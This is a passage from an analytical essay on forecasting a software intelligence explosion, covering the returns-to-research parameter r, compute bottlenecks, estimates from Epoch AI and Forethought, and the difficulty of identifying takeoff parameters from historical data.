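Suppose that human research effort grows just fast enough for A to double every 4.5 months, and that a company then permanently doubles its effort. With λ = 1.40, A immediately grows 2^1.40, or 2.6, times as fast. But because A is rising faster, further progress also gets harder faster, and the growth rate falls to 1.45 times its old value after 4.5 months and 1.1 times after a year. After two years it is almost back to its old value.

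The level of A ends up permanently 2^r times as high as it would have been, which is again a factor of 2.6 because β is so close to 1. That is 1.4 doublings, or about six months of progress at the old rate. The company gets no further ahead of its old path unless it increases its effort again.

The AI 2027 timelines model left this out. If AI made research twice as fast, the model doubled the growth rate of software for as long as the speed-up lasted. After two years at twice the speed, software would be 24 months ahead of where it would have been without the speed-up. With β = 1.01, the lead would level off at about four and a half months. The AI Futures Project later wrote that it had not realised it was making this assumption, and corrected it.

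In practice, uplift can keep growing as AI improves, rather than jumping once and staying constant, so the boost can continue. It lasts only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next one.

### When AI does all the research

With human researchers, E depends on hiring. Once AI has taken over all research, a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the research equation gives

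dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of

g = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is below β, the growth rate falls, although A continues to rise.

Doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r. When AI does the research, effort then also rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is above 1, this factor is more than 2, so the next round starts with a larger increase in effort than the last.

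Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Even at the present pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The calculation estimates the supply of research effort, but a larger supply does not by itself imply that r is above 1.

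In this model, increasing A makes AI researchers more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. Greater intelligence may help research much more than greater numbers do, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so using intelligence as the measure of output would give a lower r.

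### From r to dates

The research equation with full automation is the superexponential equation from the discussion of growth curves, with ε = λ − β = β(r − 1). If g is the growth rate at the moment when AI takes over, the earlier formula for the time to infinity becomes

T* = 1 / (ε · g)

and A reaches any multiple m of its starting value after

t = T* · (1 − m^(−ε)).

A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to g = 0.154 a month. The table uses this growth rate and β = 1.01.

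| r | Length of each doubling of A, compared with the last | Months to a 100-fold rise in A | Months to a 10,000-fold rise | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 49 | 174 | never |
| 1 | 100% | 30 | 60 | never |
| 1.1 | 93% | 24 | 39 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 87% | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| 1.386 | 76% | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 2.1 | 46% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last column marks where the model fails. It is not a forecast, and Li and colleagues present their 17-month date only as an illustration. Ord expects some limit to take effect before the model reaches infinity, as overcrowding eventually ends the exponential growth of an animal population. The hyperbola could still describe the path accurately across many orders of magnitude before then.

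The finite columns are more useful. Software would reach GATE's limit of a 10,000-fold improvement in 16 months if r is 1.386, in five years if r is 1, and in more than 14 years if r is 0.8. But a constant r is least plausible near such a limit. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore make the returns less favourable as software approaches its limits, which slows progress late in the simulation.

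All these times are proportional to the starting doubling time, and it isn't clear that 4.5 months is right. The figure resembles estimates for METR's time horizon, which also rises when companies buy more chips, whereas A measures only software efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a common estimate, it doubles every 7.6 months, and the 17 months become 28. Automation might also raise the growth rate abruptly when AI first takes over the research, which would shorten these times. Davidson and Houlden make this initial speed-up a separate parameter.

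The date also depends on β, not just on r, because ε depends on both. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the effort immediately brings 2.6 times the progress, whereas Jones's theory, in Ord's account, allows λ to be at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 and β to 0.72 leaves r at 1.386 but delays the infinity from 17 months to 23. Past data constrain r better than they constrain λ and β separately, so this uncertainty about the date remains even if researchers agree on r.

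Chance also affects when the explosion comes. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random intervals, with all parameters known exactly. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. The range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each improvement doubles A, and to 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies A by ten.

The equation E = kA also requires the company to devote a constant share of its AI workforce to improving AI. If it moved half to other work, such as safety research, A would become infinite after about 44 months, 2.6 times as late. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to keep increasing the share it diverts. Li and colleagues calculate that this share would be 47% when A reaches ten times its starting value and 85% when it reaches a thousand times.

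### How researchers estimate r

No one has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from the human period. When software improves at a steady rate, g is constant, and E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That gives

r = g_A / g_E

where g_A is the growth rate of software quality and g_E that of research effort. If software quality doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. The formula is simple, but neither growth rate is easy to measure.

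Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI had already applied this approach in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that they found r may exceed 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a later analysis for Epoch AI, estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, using the OpenAlex database, and compared this with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models, but the uncertainties are large enough that r could be above or below 1.

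For language models, Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computation grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, which are continuously compounded rates of 1.3 and 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give computation a weight of about two thirds, its estimated share of research spending, so effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year, a rate of 1.1, and dividing this by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. Measuring effort by OpenAI's resources instead of by the number of papers therefore lowers the estimate for language models from well above 1 to just below it.

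Neither measure captures all the effort behind language models. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and chips misses the academic research the company drew on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort. If so, including it would lower g_E and raise r.

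The figures for software quality are also weak. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation holds during a takeoff. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but a takeoff model applies it to an AI workforce that grows by orders of magnitude.

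Chan and colleagues take their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, so their central estimate of r does not independently support a value above 1. They calculate from the same estimates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stays constant and nothing else slows it.

The research organisation Forethought has done much of the other modelling. Davidson and Houlden define r much as Ho and Whitfill do, as the balance between ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. They start from how much the computation needed for the same AI performance has fallen over time, then raise the estimate because AI has also become more capable with the same computation. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and simulate only that half. Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors, and Whitfill co-wrote the main studies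 of both r and compute bottlenecks, so a few people have produced most of the evidence.

Hardware research seems to have higher returns, with a median of 5.2 in the estimate that GATE uses. But building factories and chips takes years, so the hardware loop can do little to speed up the first months of a takeoff. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economy-wide model that combines the two feedback loops. In this model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

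Tadepalli questions whether one number can describe the return. The standard equation implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a brilliant researcher, and that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore defines separate returns for efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a given amount of computation, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the upper limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1, because more AI labour doesn't help with tasks AI can't do, and covering more tasks without adding labour spreads the existing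 supply more thinly.

He takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies, which disagree by a factor of ten. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths, assuming that long tasks become rarer according to a power law. The efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Of his random parameter draws, 49% produce an explosion, and efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. His efficiency figure agrees better with the estimate from OpenAI's resources than with the estimates from paper counts. His approach also has an advantage over estimates that start from full automation, because his conditions depend on how fast AI takes over tasks, which researchers can already observe.

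### Experiments need chips

Setting E proportional to A assumes that research needs only AI researchers. In practice, they also need computation to test their ideas, and software improvements do not add chips. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computation per researcher. If σ is high, a company short of chips can compensate by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, so adding more researchers than the available computation can support does not speed up research.

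Economists often combine the two inputs in the formula

E = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where L is labour, K is computation for experiments and γ is the weight on computation. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and unlimited labour raises E only to a ceiling. With both inputs starting at 1 and equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, or σ = 0.83, it is 2⁵, or 32. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the same ρ and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is only 2. So a bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration could still permit a very large temporary one, depending on how far σ is below 1.

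Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion requires when the amount of computation is fixed:

| Substitution between labour and computation | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant human staff and no AI help.

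Even the middle case changes the conclusion from past data. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on computation, only a third of r counts, so r would have to exceed 3 for an explosion. They point out that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. The correction is smaller if labour has a weight of 0.55, the exponent in Greenblatt's formula for research progress. The highest central estimate then falls from 1.9 to 1.05, and the lowest falls to 0.66. An r of 1.386 therefore supports an explosion only if labour can replace computation fairly easily.

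Progress doesn't stop when the corrected r is below 1, because companies keep buying chips. If AI does all the research, σ is 1 and computation for experiments grows at a rate g_K, software growth settles at

g_A = γ · r · g_K / (1 − (1−γ) · r)

With the OpenAI figures (γ = 0.67, r = 0.96 and g_K = 1.3), the growth rate is 1.2 a year, so software efficiency would improve about 3.4-fold each year instead of threefold. Full automation would also cause a surge at the start, when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people, but after that it would make little difference to the growth rate.

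### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They tested whether companies used more computation per employee when wages rose relative to the price of renting chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computation. Under that estimate, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

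They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models. In this version, the second input to research is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, so a tenfold larger model makes each experiment ten times as large. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

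Both results come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Measured in such experiments, computation became relatively more expensive while its share of spending grew, so companies probably can't easily replace it with more researchers.

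The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they set it at a third of training computation for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. There is also evidence against the first version. If total computation were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

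Whitfill and Wu's conditions do not change if AI researchers stay equally good at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models. If researchers keep getting better at this, however, the same chips yield more useful experiments over time, and the bottleneck weakens. Chan and colleagues think such improvement is plausible but consider the evidence mixed. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning different computing budgets to researchers and comparing the improvements they find. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, which requires enough chips for a leading-scale training run. Few organisations have that many.

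### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the research equation, AI researchers can also use each improvement immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once. This alternative is harder to estimate than r.

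Ord traces the problem to the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. As with the fixed delay discussed earlier, software stays finite at every date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord adds that even an equation without a delay can give faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. His simplest example replaces the power of A in the automated research equation with A · log(A). The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A never becomes infinite. A modeller who uses a power of A excludes this kind of growth.

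Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to a short generation time, because they can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly after its initial training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster during a takeoff. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much either approach can shorten the wait. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, so that software improvements take effect only after training. This made simulated takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

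### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model does not take a single r from past data. It assumes that once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because computation for experiments is limited. Better research taste still helps, because a researcher with good taste gets more out of each experiment. The model therefore examines whether improvements in taste alone, with no extra chips or better coding, would make progress accelerate after full automation.

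The answer depends mainly on three parameters. The first is how much more valuable a top researcher's choice of experiments is than a median researcher's. The second, the taste slope, is how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows. The modellers based it on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. The third is how fast ideas get harder to find. A steeper slope or a larger gap between researchers favours acceleration, while a faster rise in difficulty works against it.

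With the median parameters of December 2025, progress does not accelerate through taste alone. Each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes 20% longer than the last. But the uncertainty is wide. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each takes at most 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as fast an acceleration as in the AI 2027 takeoff model.

These figures can be roughly compared with r, because in the simple research equation each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings that lengthen by 20% correspond to an r of about 0.8, and doublings that shorten by 30% correspond to about 2.1. The AI Futures Model's median is therefore more cautious than the estimates from paper counts, though it is based on different evidence. Its simulations can still reach superintelligence with an r below 1 in this sense,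 because the full model also includes growing computing power and further gains from automated coding.

The change from AI 2027 comes mostly from the taste slope. The older takeoff model had no such parameter, and its diminishing returns were based on the modellers' guess about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The new slope is at least tied to measured abilities, but it depends on the assumption that AI taste will improve about as fast as other skills.

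The August 2026 revision drew on early results from P-Zero Research's direct test of research taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appeared to match expert humans on the test's tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his median taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecast, chose a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35. Kokotajlo left his slope at 3 and his ratio at about 4.

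AI taste may look best on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November update, AI models failed at designing new evaluations, which requires taste but has no answers to check against. If that failure is more typical of research than performance on checkable tasks, the revision moved the slope in the wrong direction.

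## Why historical data do not settle the parameters

More observations usually make an estimate more precise, but they can't distinguish between two values of a parameter that predict the same observations. A parameter is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single out one value. Several parameters in takeoff models are not identifiable. Others would be identifiable with data that exist only inside AI companies or won't exist until the takeoff has begun.

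### Two sets of parameters with the same past

When research effort and software quality grow at constant rates, a record of their growth determines r, the ratio of λ (the return to effort) to β (how fast ideas get harder to find), but not λ or β separately. For example, one model might use the central values of Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and another might use half of each, 0.70 and 0.505. Both have an r of 1.386, so in both models software quality grows 1.386 times as fast as effort in every year of the record. Each model also has a constant that sets its units, so the levels match too. No statistical method can distinguish the two models from this record, however long it is.

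The two models' predictions diverge once AI takes over the research, because the acceleration then depends on λ − β, which is 0.39 in the first model and 0.195 in the second. In the table, software doubles every 4.5 months at full automation.

| Time after full automation until | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| Software is 100 times as efficient | 14 months | 20 months |
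| Software is 10,000 times as efficient | 16 months | 28 months |
| The equation reaches infinity | 17 months | 33 months |

Tadepalli finds the same problem in his model, where growth rates identify the returns to research but not the separate exponents that determine them. We can therefore learn much more from past growth about whether progress would accelerate, which depends on r, than about how quickly it would. Economic theory helps a little, because Jones's upper bound of 1 on λ rules out the first model, but it allows every smaller λ.

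The two models predict different results after a sudden change in research effort. If a company doubled its effort overnight, software would immediately improve 2.6 times as fast as before in the first model and 1.6 times as fast in the second. After four and a half months, it would be improving about 1.4 times as fast as before the change in both models. After a year, software would be 2.4 times as good as on its old path in the first model and 1.9 times as good in the second. Telling the models apart would require measuring software quality to well within 25%, soon after an abrupt change. But companies have mostly expanded steadily, and estimates of software progress disagree by much more than 25%.

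### What companies do not publish

Even estimating r requires two growth rates, and outsiders measure neither well. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods for estimating equations of this kind and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

Estimates of how fast research effort has grown depend on what counts as effort. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. If computation for experiments also counts, OpenAI's effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli's baseline for software is a growth rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. Dividing 0.92 by the equivalent rate for each measure of effort gives an r of 1.1 for OpenAI's staff, 4.4 for staff across the sector, and 0.8 for OpenAI's staff and computation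 combined. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading companies as his measure.

Those staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took theirs from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they had to assume that the mix stayed constant. They took wages from financial statements, which covered DeepMind for 2014–2023 but OpenAI only for its years as a nonprofit, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

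AI agents now contribute to research too, which makes research effort even harder to measure. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues warn against reading such figures as estimates of research effort, partly because OpenAI's computing power was also growing and people still had to steer the work. An agent may also get much less or much more done in a workday than a researcher does.

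### Staff and computation grew together

Even if companies published all of this, it would be hard to tell whether more staff or more computing power caused an improvement, because both grew at the same time.

Two accounts of research fit the growth of OpenAI's staff, computation and software from 2022 to 2025 exactly, but they imply opposite results from full automation. The first uses Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on computation, which gives an r of 0.96. With a fixed number of chips and an elasticity of substitution of 1, fully automated research then slows down. The second assumes that computation adds nothing to research, so r is software growth divided by staff growth alone, which is 1.29, and fully automated research accelerates. Telling them apart would require data from years in which a company bought chips without hiring, or hired without buying chips.

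Whitfill and Wu looked for such variation in their 27 company-years and found that rising training computation explained much of what they observed. They acknowledge that causation may run in both directions.

Their assumption that research computation is always a third of training computation creates a further problem. They try to explain research computation per employee, and their second version uses training computation as one of the explanatory variables, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation. That version explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the first, but some of this fit comes from the assumption. The fit is therefore poor evidence that more researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments.

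"Computation" also covers several inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computation companies use for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and adds human labour and data as further inputs. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop. Companies have expanded their staff and all three uses of computation, so a smooth record of progress does not show which input would run short first if the others grew a thousandfold.

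### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The last column of the table shows each growth rate divided by Tadepalli's figure for research staff growth, 0.86 a year.

| What the estimate is based on | Improvement per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | not reported | 0.1 |
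| Image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | 1.1 |
| Language-model training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Models with the best algorithms of their time | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 2.6 |

The implied values are rough because they compare staff growth since 2022 with software progress since 2012. Tadepalli pools the first four estimates into a baseline. He gives half the weight to the estimate based on the price of running models, because a takeoff depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and splits the rest equally among the other three. Prices are an indirect measure because they also reflect cheaper hardware and other causes. Before any correction for these, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending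 on the test and the score.

The ninefold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on one capability scale and then estimates how much of the rise in capability can be explained by training computation. The result depends on a slope, k, which measures how much capability rises with training computation when the algorithms stay the same. Much of the estimate's uncertainty comes from k.

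Suppose, for example, that capability rises by 15 points a year while training computation grows 4.5-fold. If a tenfold increase in computation alone would add 15 points, effective compute grew tenfold and algorithms contributed a factor of 10/4.5, or 2.2. If it would add only 10 points, effective compute grew 32-fold and algorithms contributed a factor of 7. If it would add 7.5 points, algorithms contributed a factor of 22. Halving the assumed gain from 15 to 7.5 points therefore makes the estimate of algorithmic progress ten times as large, even though the capability scores and the computation are the same.

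The lowest figure in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind an earlier result. Ho and colleagues had found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, but together the components made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. After adding published estimates for the innovations they did not test, they could account for less than a factor of 100.

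They propose that the rest arises because some algorithms' advantage grows with the amount of computation a company uses. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM. In experiments with models of up to 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. A researcher who compared the same two designs at ever larger scales would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything new.

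Gundlach and colleagues use extrapolation to account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The change of design contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, while all the other innovations over 11 years contributed a factor of only 2.6.

A software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen with a fixed stock of chips, but the computation used to train notable models has historically grown about fourfold a year. Any takeoff model that uses measured efficiency growth therefore includes whatever the growth in computation contributed to it. If most of the efficiency gains needed growing computation, r for a fixed stock of chips could be far below the usual estimates.

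The evidence for such a low value is limited. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from very small models to training runs many orders of magnitude larger, and their total still falls short of 22,000. Their data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and cover only the initial training of language models. AI researchers might also find better algorithms for a fixed scale if they had a reason to look for them. But the study shows that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scale and on the older algorithm used for comparison.

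### Many curves through the same points

The time-horizon record has a similar weakness, because the modeller decides which observations to trust. titotal produced the six curves described earlier, with dates from mid-2026 to never, partly by varying these choices. The fastest curve excludes the earliest models because their horizons were too short to mean much. Another starts in 2024, on the assumption that a new training method had begun a new trend, and the long-run exponential uses all the data. All of these choices are defensible. METR's record had only 11 models at the time, while the AI 2027 curve with its research speed-up has at least six adjustable parameters.

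The logistic curve, which levels off, is the hardest to exclude because it looks almost exactly like an exponential while it is far below its ceiling. When the exponential has reached a tenth of that ceiling, the logistic curve is only about 9% below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than a factor of ten, so a 9% difference would be too small to detect. Data from the early part of a logistic curve do not determine its ceiling, which is why titotal calls the ten-hour ceiling in his example arbitrary. When he fitted a logistic curve to results on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks, the fitted curve showed AI already close to the ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead chosen a ceiling above the best human performance and fitted the rest of the curve to the data.

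Estimates of r also depend on which curve the modeller chooses. A modeller who assumes that research speed depends on a power of A rules out, before looking at any data, the growth Ord describes, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

### Full automation leaves no record

Some parameters, such as the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, have almost no effect until AI does a large share of the research. If AI can do 1% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most 1% when tasks cannot substitute for each other, and by at most 2.6% when the elasticity is 0.61, Tadepalli's value. No one could detect that difference in historical data, but it becomes very large once AI does most of the research.

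Tadepalli writes that no estimate of this elasticity exists for AI research. He takes his value from GATE, and such values draw on evidence about how machines replace labour in the whole economy. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, so by their own account their data contain hardly any automated research.

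Full automation would also change the ratio of computation to researchers in a direction that the historical data do not cover. OpenAI's spending on computation grew faster than its staff, so each researcher had more computation every year. Full automation would suddenly add millions of AI researchers to the same chips, leaving each with much less. A formula that fits the past perfectly may therefore be badly wrong about full automation.

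Tadepalli's task-based conditions avoid part of this difficulty, but his model always leaves some tasks for people, and he says that studying full automation would need a different model. Models that start from full automation have to use parameters from the period before it, and those parameters may no longer apply.

### How soon could an observer detect acceleration?

Data may settle the matter once the feedback loop is running. Li and colleagues examine this possibility with the idealised test described earlier in the discussion of time horizons. An observer waits for a fixed number of improvements, then decides once whether their rate is constant or rises by the same factor with each improvement.

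If ℓ is the logarithm of that factor, the rates predicted by the two hypotheses differ by ℓ after one improvement, 2ℓ after two and so on, on a logarithmic scale. The evidence in each waiting time is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so n improvements supply evidence proportional to

ℓ² · (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ² · n³ / 3

The observer needs a fixed amount of evidence to keep the error rate fixed, so the required number of improvements, n, is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements. Together these produce only half as much total acceleration, so the observer finds out earlier when progress comes in small steps.

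The exact results for the 5% error rate use the paper's illustrative values, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time then left before infinity | Share of the expected total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
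| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each improvement doubles capability, the observer has to wait for nine improvements. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start and improving 11 times as fast, and less than two months remain on average. If each improvement is 1%, the observer can decide when research is only 1.7 times as fast as at the start.

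Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the observer, who sees every improvement and its exact date, knows the starting rate and the possible acceleration, and knows that any acceleration began with the first observation. A real observer would not know the starting rate. Li and colleagues expect this to raise the required number of observations by a factor of about 1.6, but they have not proved it. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to distinguish from steady growth. Any real monitor would also check after every improvement, which creates more chances of a false alarm and needs a different test.

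It is also unclear what to count, because the size of an improvement in this preprint has no direct empirical counterpart. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all produced by an internal AI model. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting discoveries could reasonably have recorded 722, 719 or 372.

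A company might still detect acceleration sooner than this test implies, because it can use information the model leaves out, such as how much of the research its AI systems are doing. Outsiders get less of this information, and get it later.

### What partial evidence rules out

Weak data can still exclude many values. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to argue that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, though they acknowledge that the data are limited and the assumptions stylised. One 90% interval they cite, from 0.73 to 2.09, leaves that question open but makes an r of 0.2 or 10 unlikely.

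As an illustration, Li and colleagues turn this interval into a distribution of dates, which gives a 74% probability that r exceeds 1. If r exceeds 1, the median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years. This distribution is much narrower than complete ignorance would give, but the calculation fixes β at 1.01. Halving β while leaving the distribution of r unchanged would double every waiting time and move the median to almost three years.

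Forecasters can also use past data to reject a formula chosen for its predictions about the future, even when the data don't show which formula is right. titotal applied the AI 2027 formula for research speed-ups to past years and found that it implied AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. This conflicted with the beliefs of the forecasters themselves, since Jurkovic, one of them, estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. To match a 10% speed-up since 2022, the formula would have needed a multiplier of only 1.17 at the superhuman coder level, much smaller than the one the forecasters used.

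Several measurements would separate parameters that the historical data mix together. A company could distinguish λ from β by tracking software efficiency month by month after moving many researchers onto or off a project. Randomly assigning computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, would show how far people can replace chips. Training old and new algorithms at several scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did but with much larger models, would show how much of the progress does not depend on more computation. Measuring how fast the cost of running frontier models falls at a fixed level of performance may be the most valuable, since Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

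Companies already hold some of the necessary data. For its automation index, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings and inferred automation from time horizons instead. If companies published category-level figures along with the pace of research, those data would become more informative as automation advances. At 50% automation, research output could at most double if tasks cannot replace each other, but could rise about sixfold at Tadepalli's elasticity. A research group working four times as fast could then rule out the first case.

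## Choosing parameters because they seem plausible

When the data don't determine a parameter, most modellers rely on judgement. A forecaster who has followed the field for years knows things that no dataset records, and an informed guess can be better than a value fitted to 11 data points. But errors of judgement are hard to find, because a guessed number looks the same in the code as a measured one.

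### Adjusting an input until the output looks right

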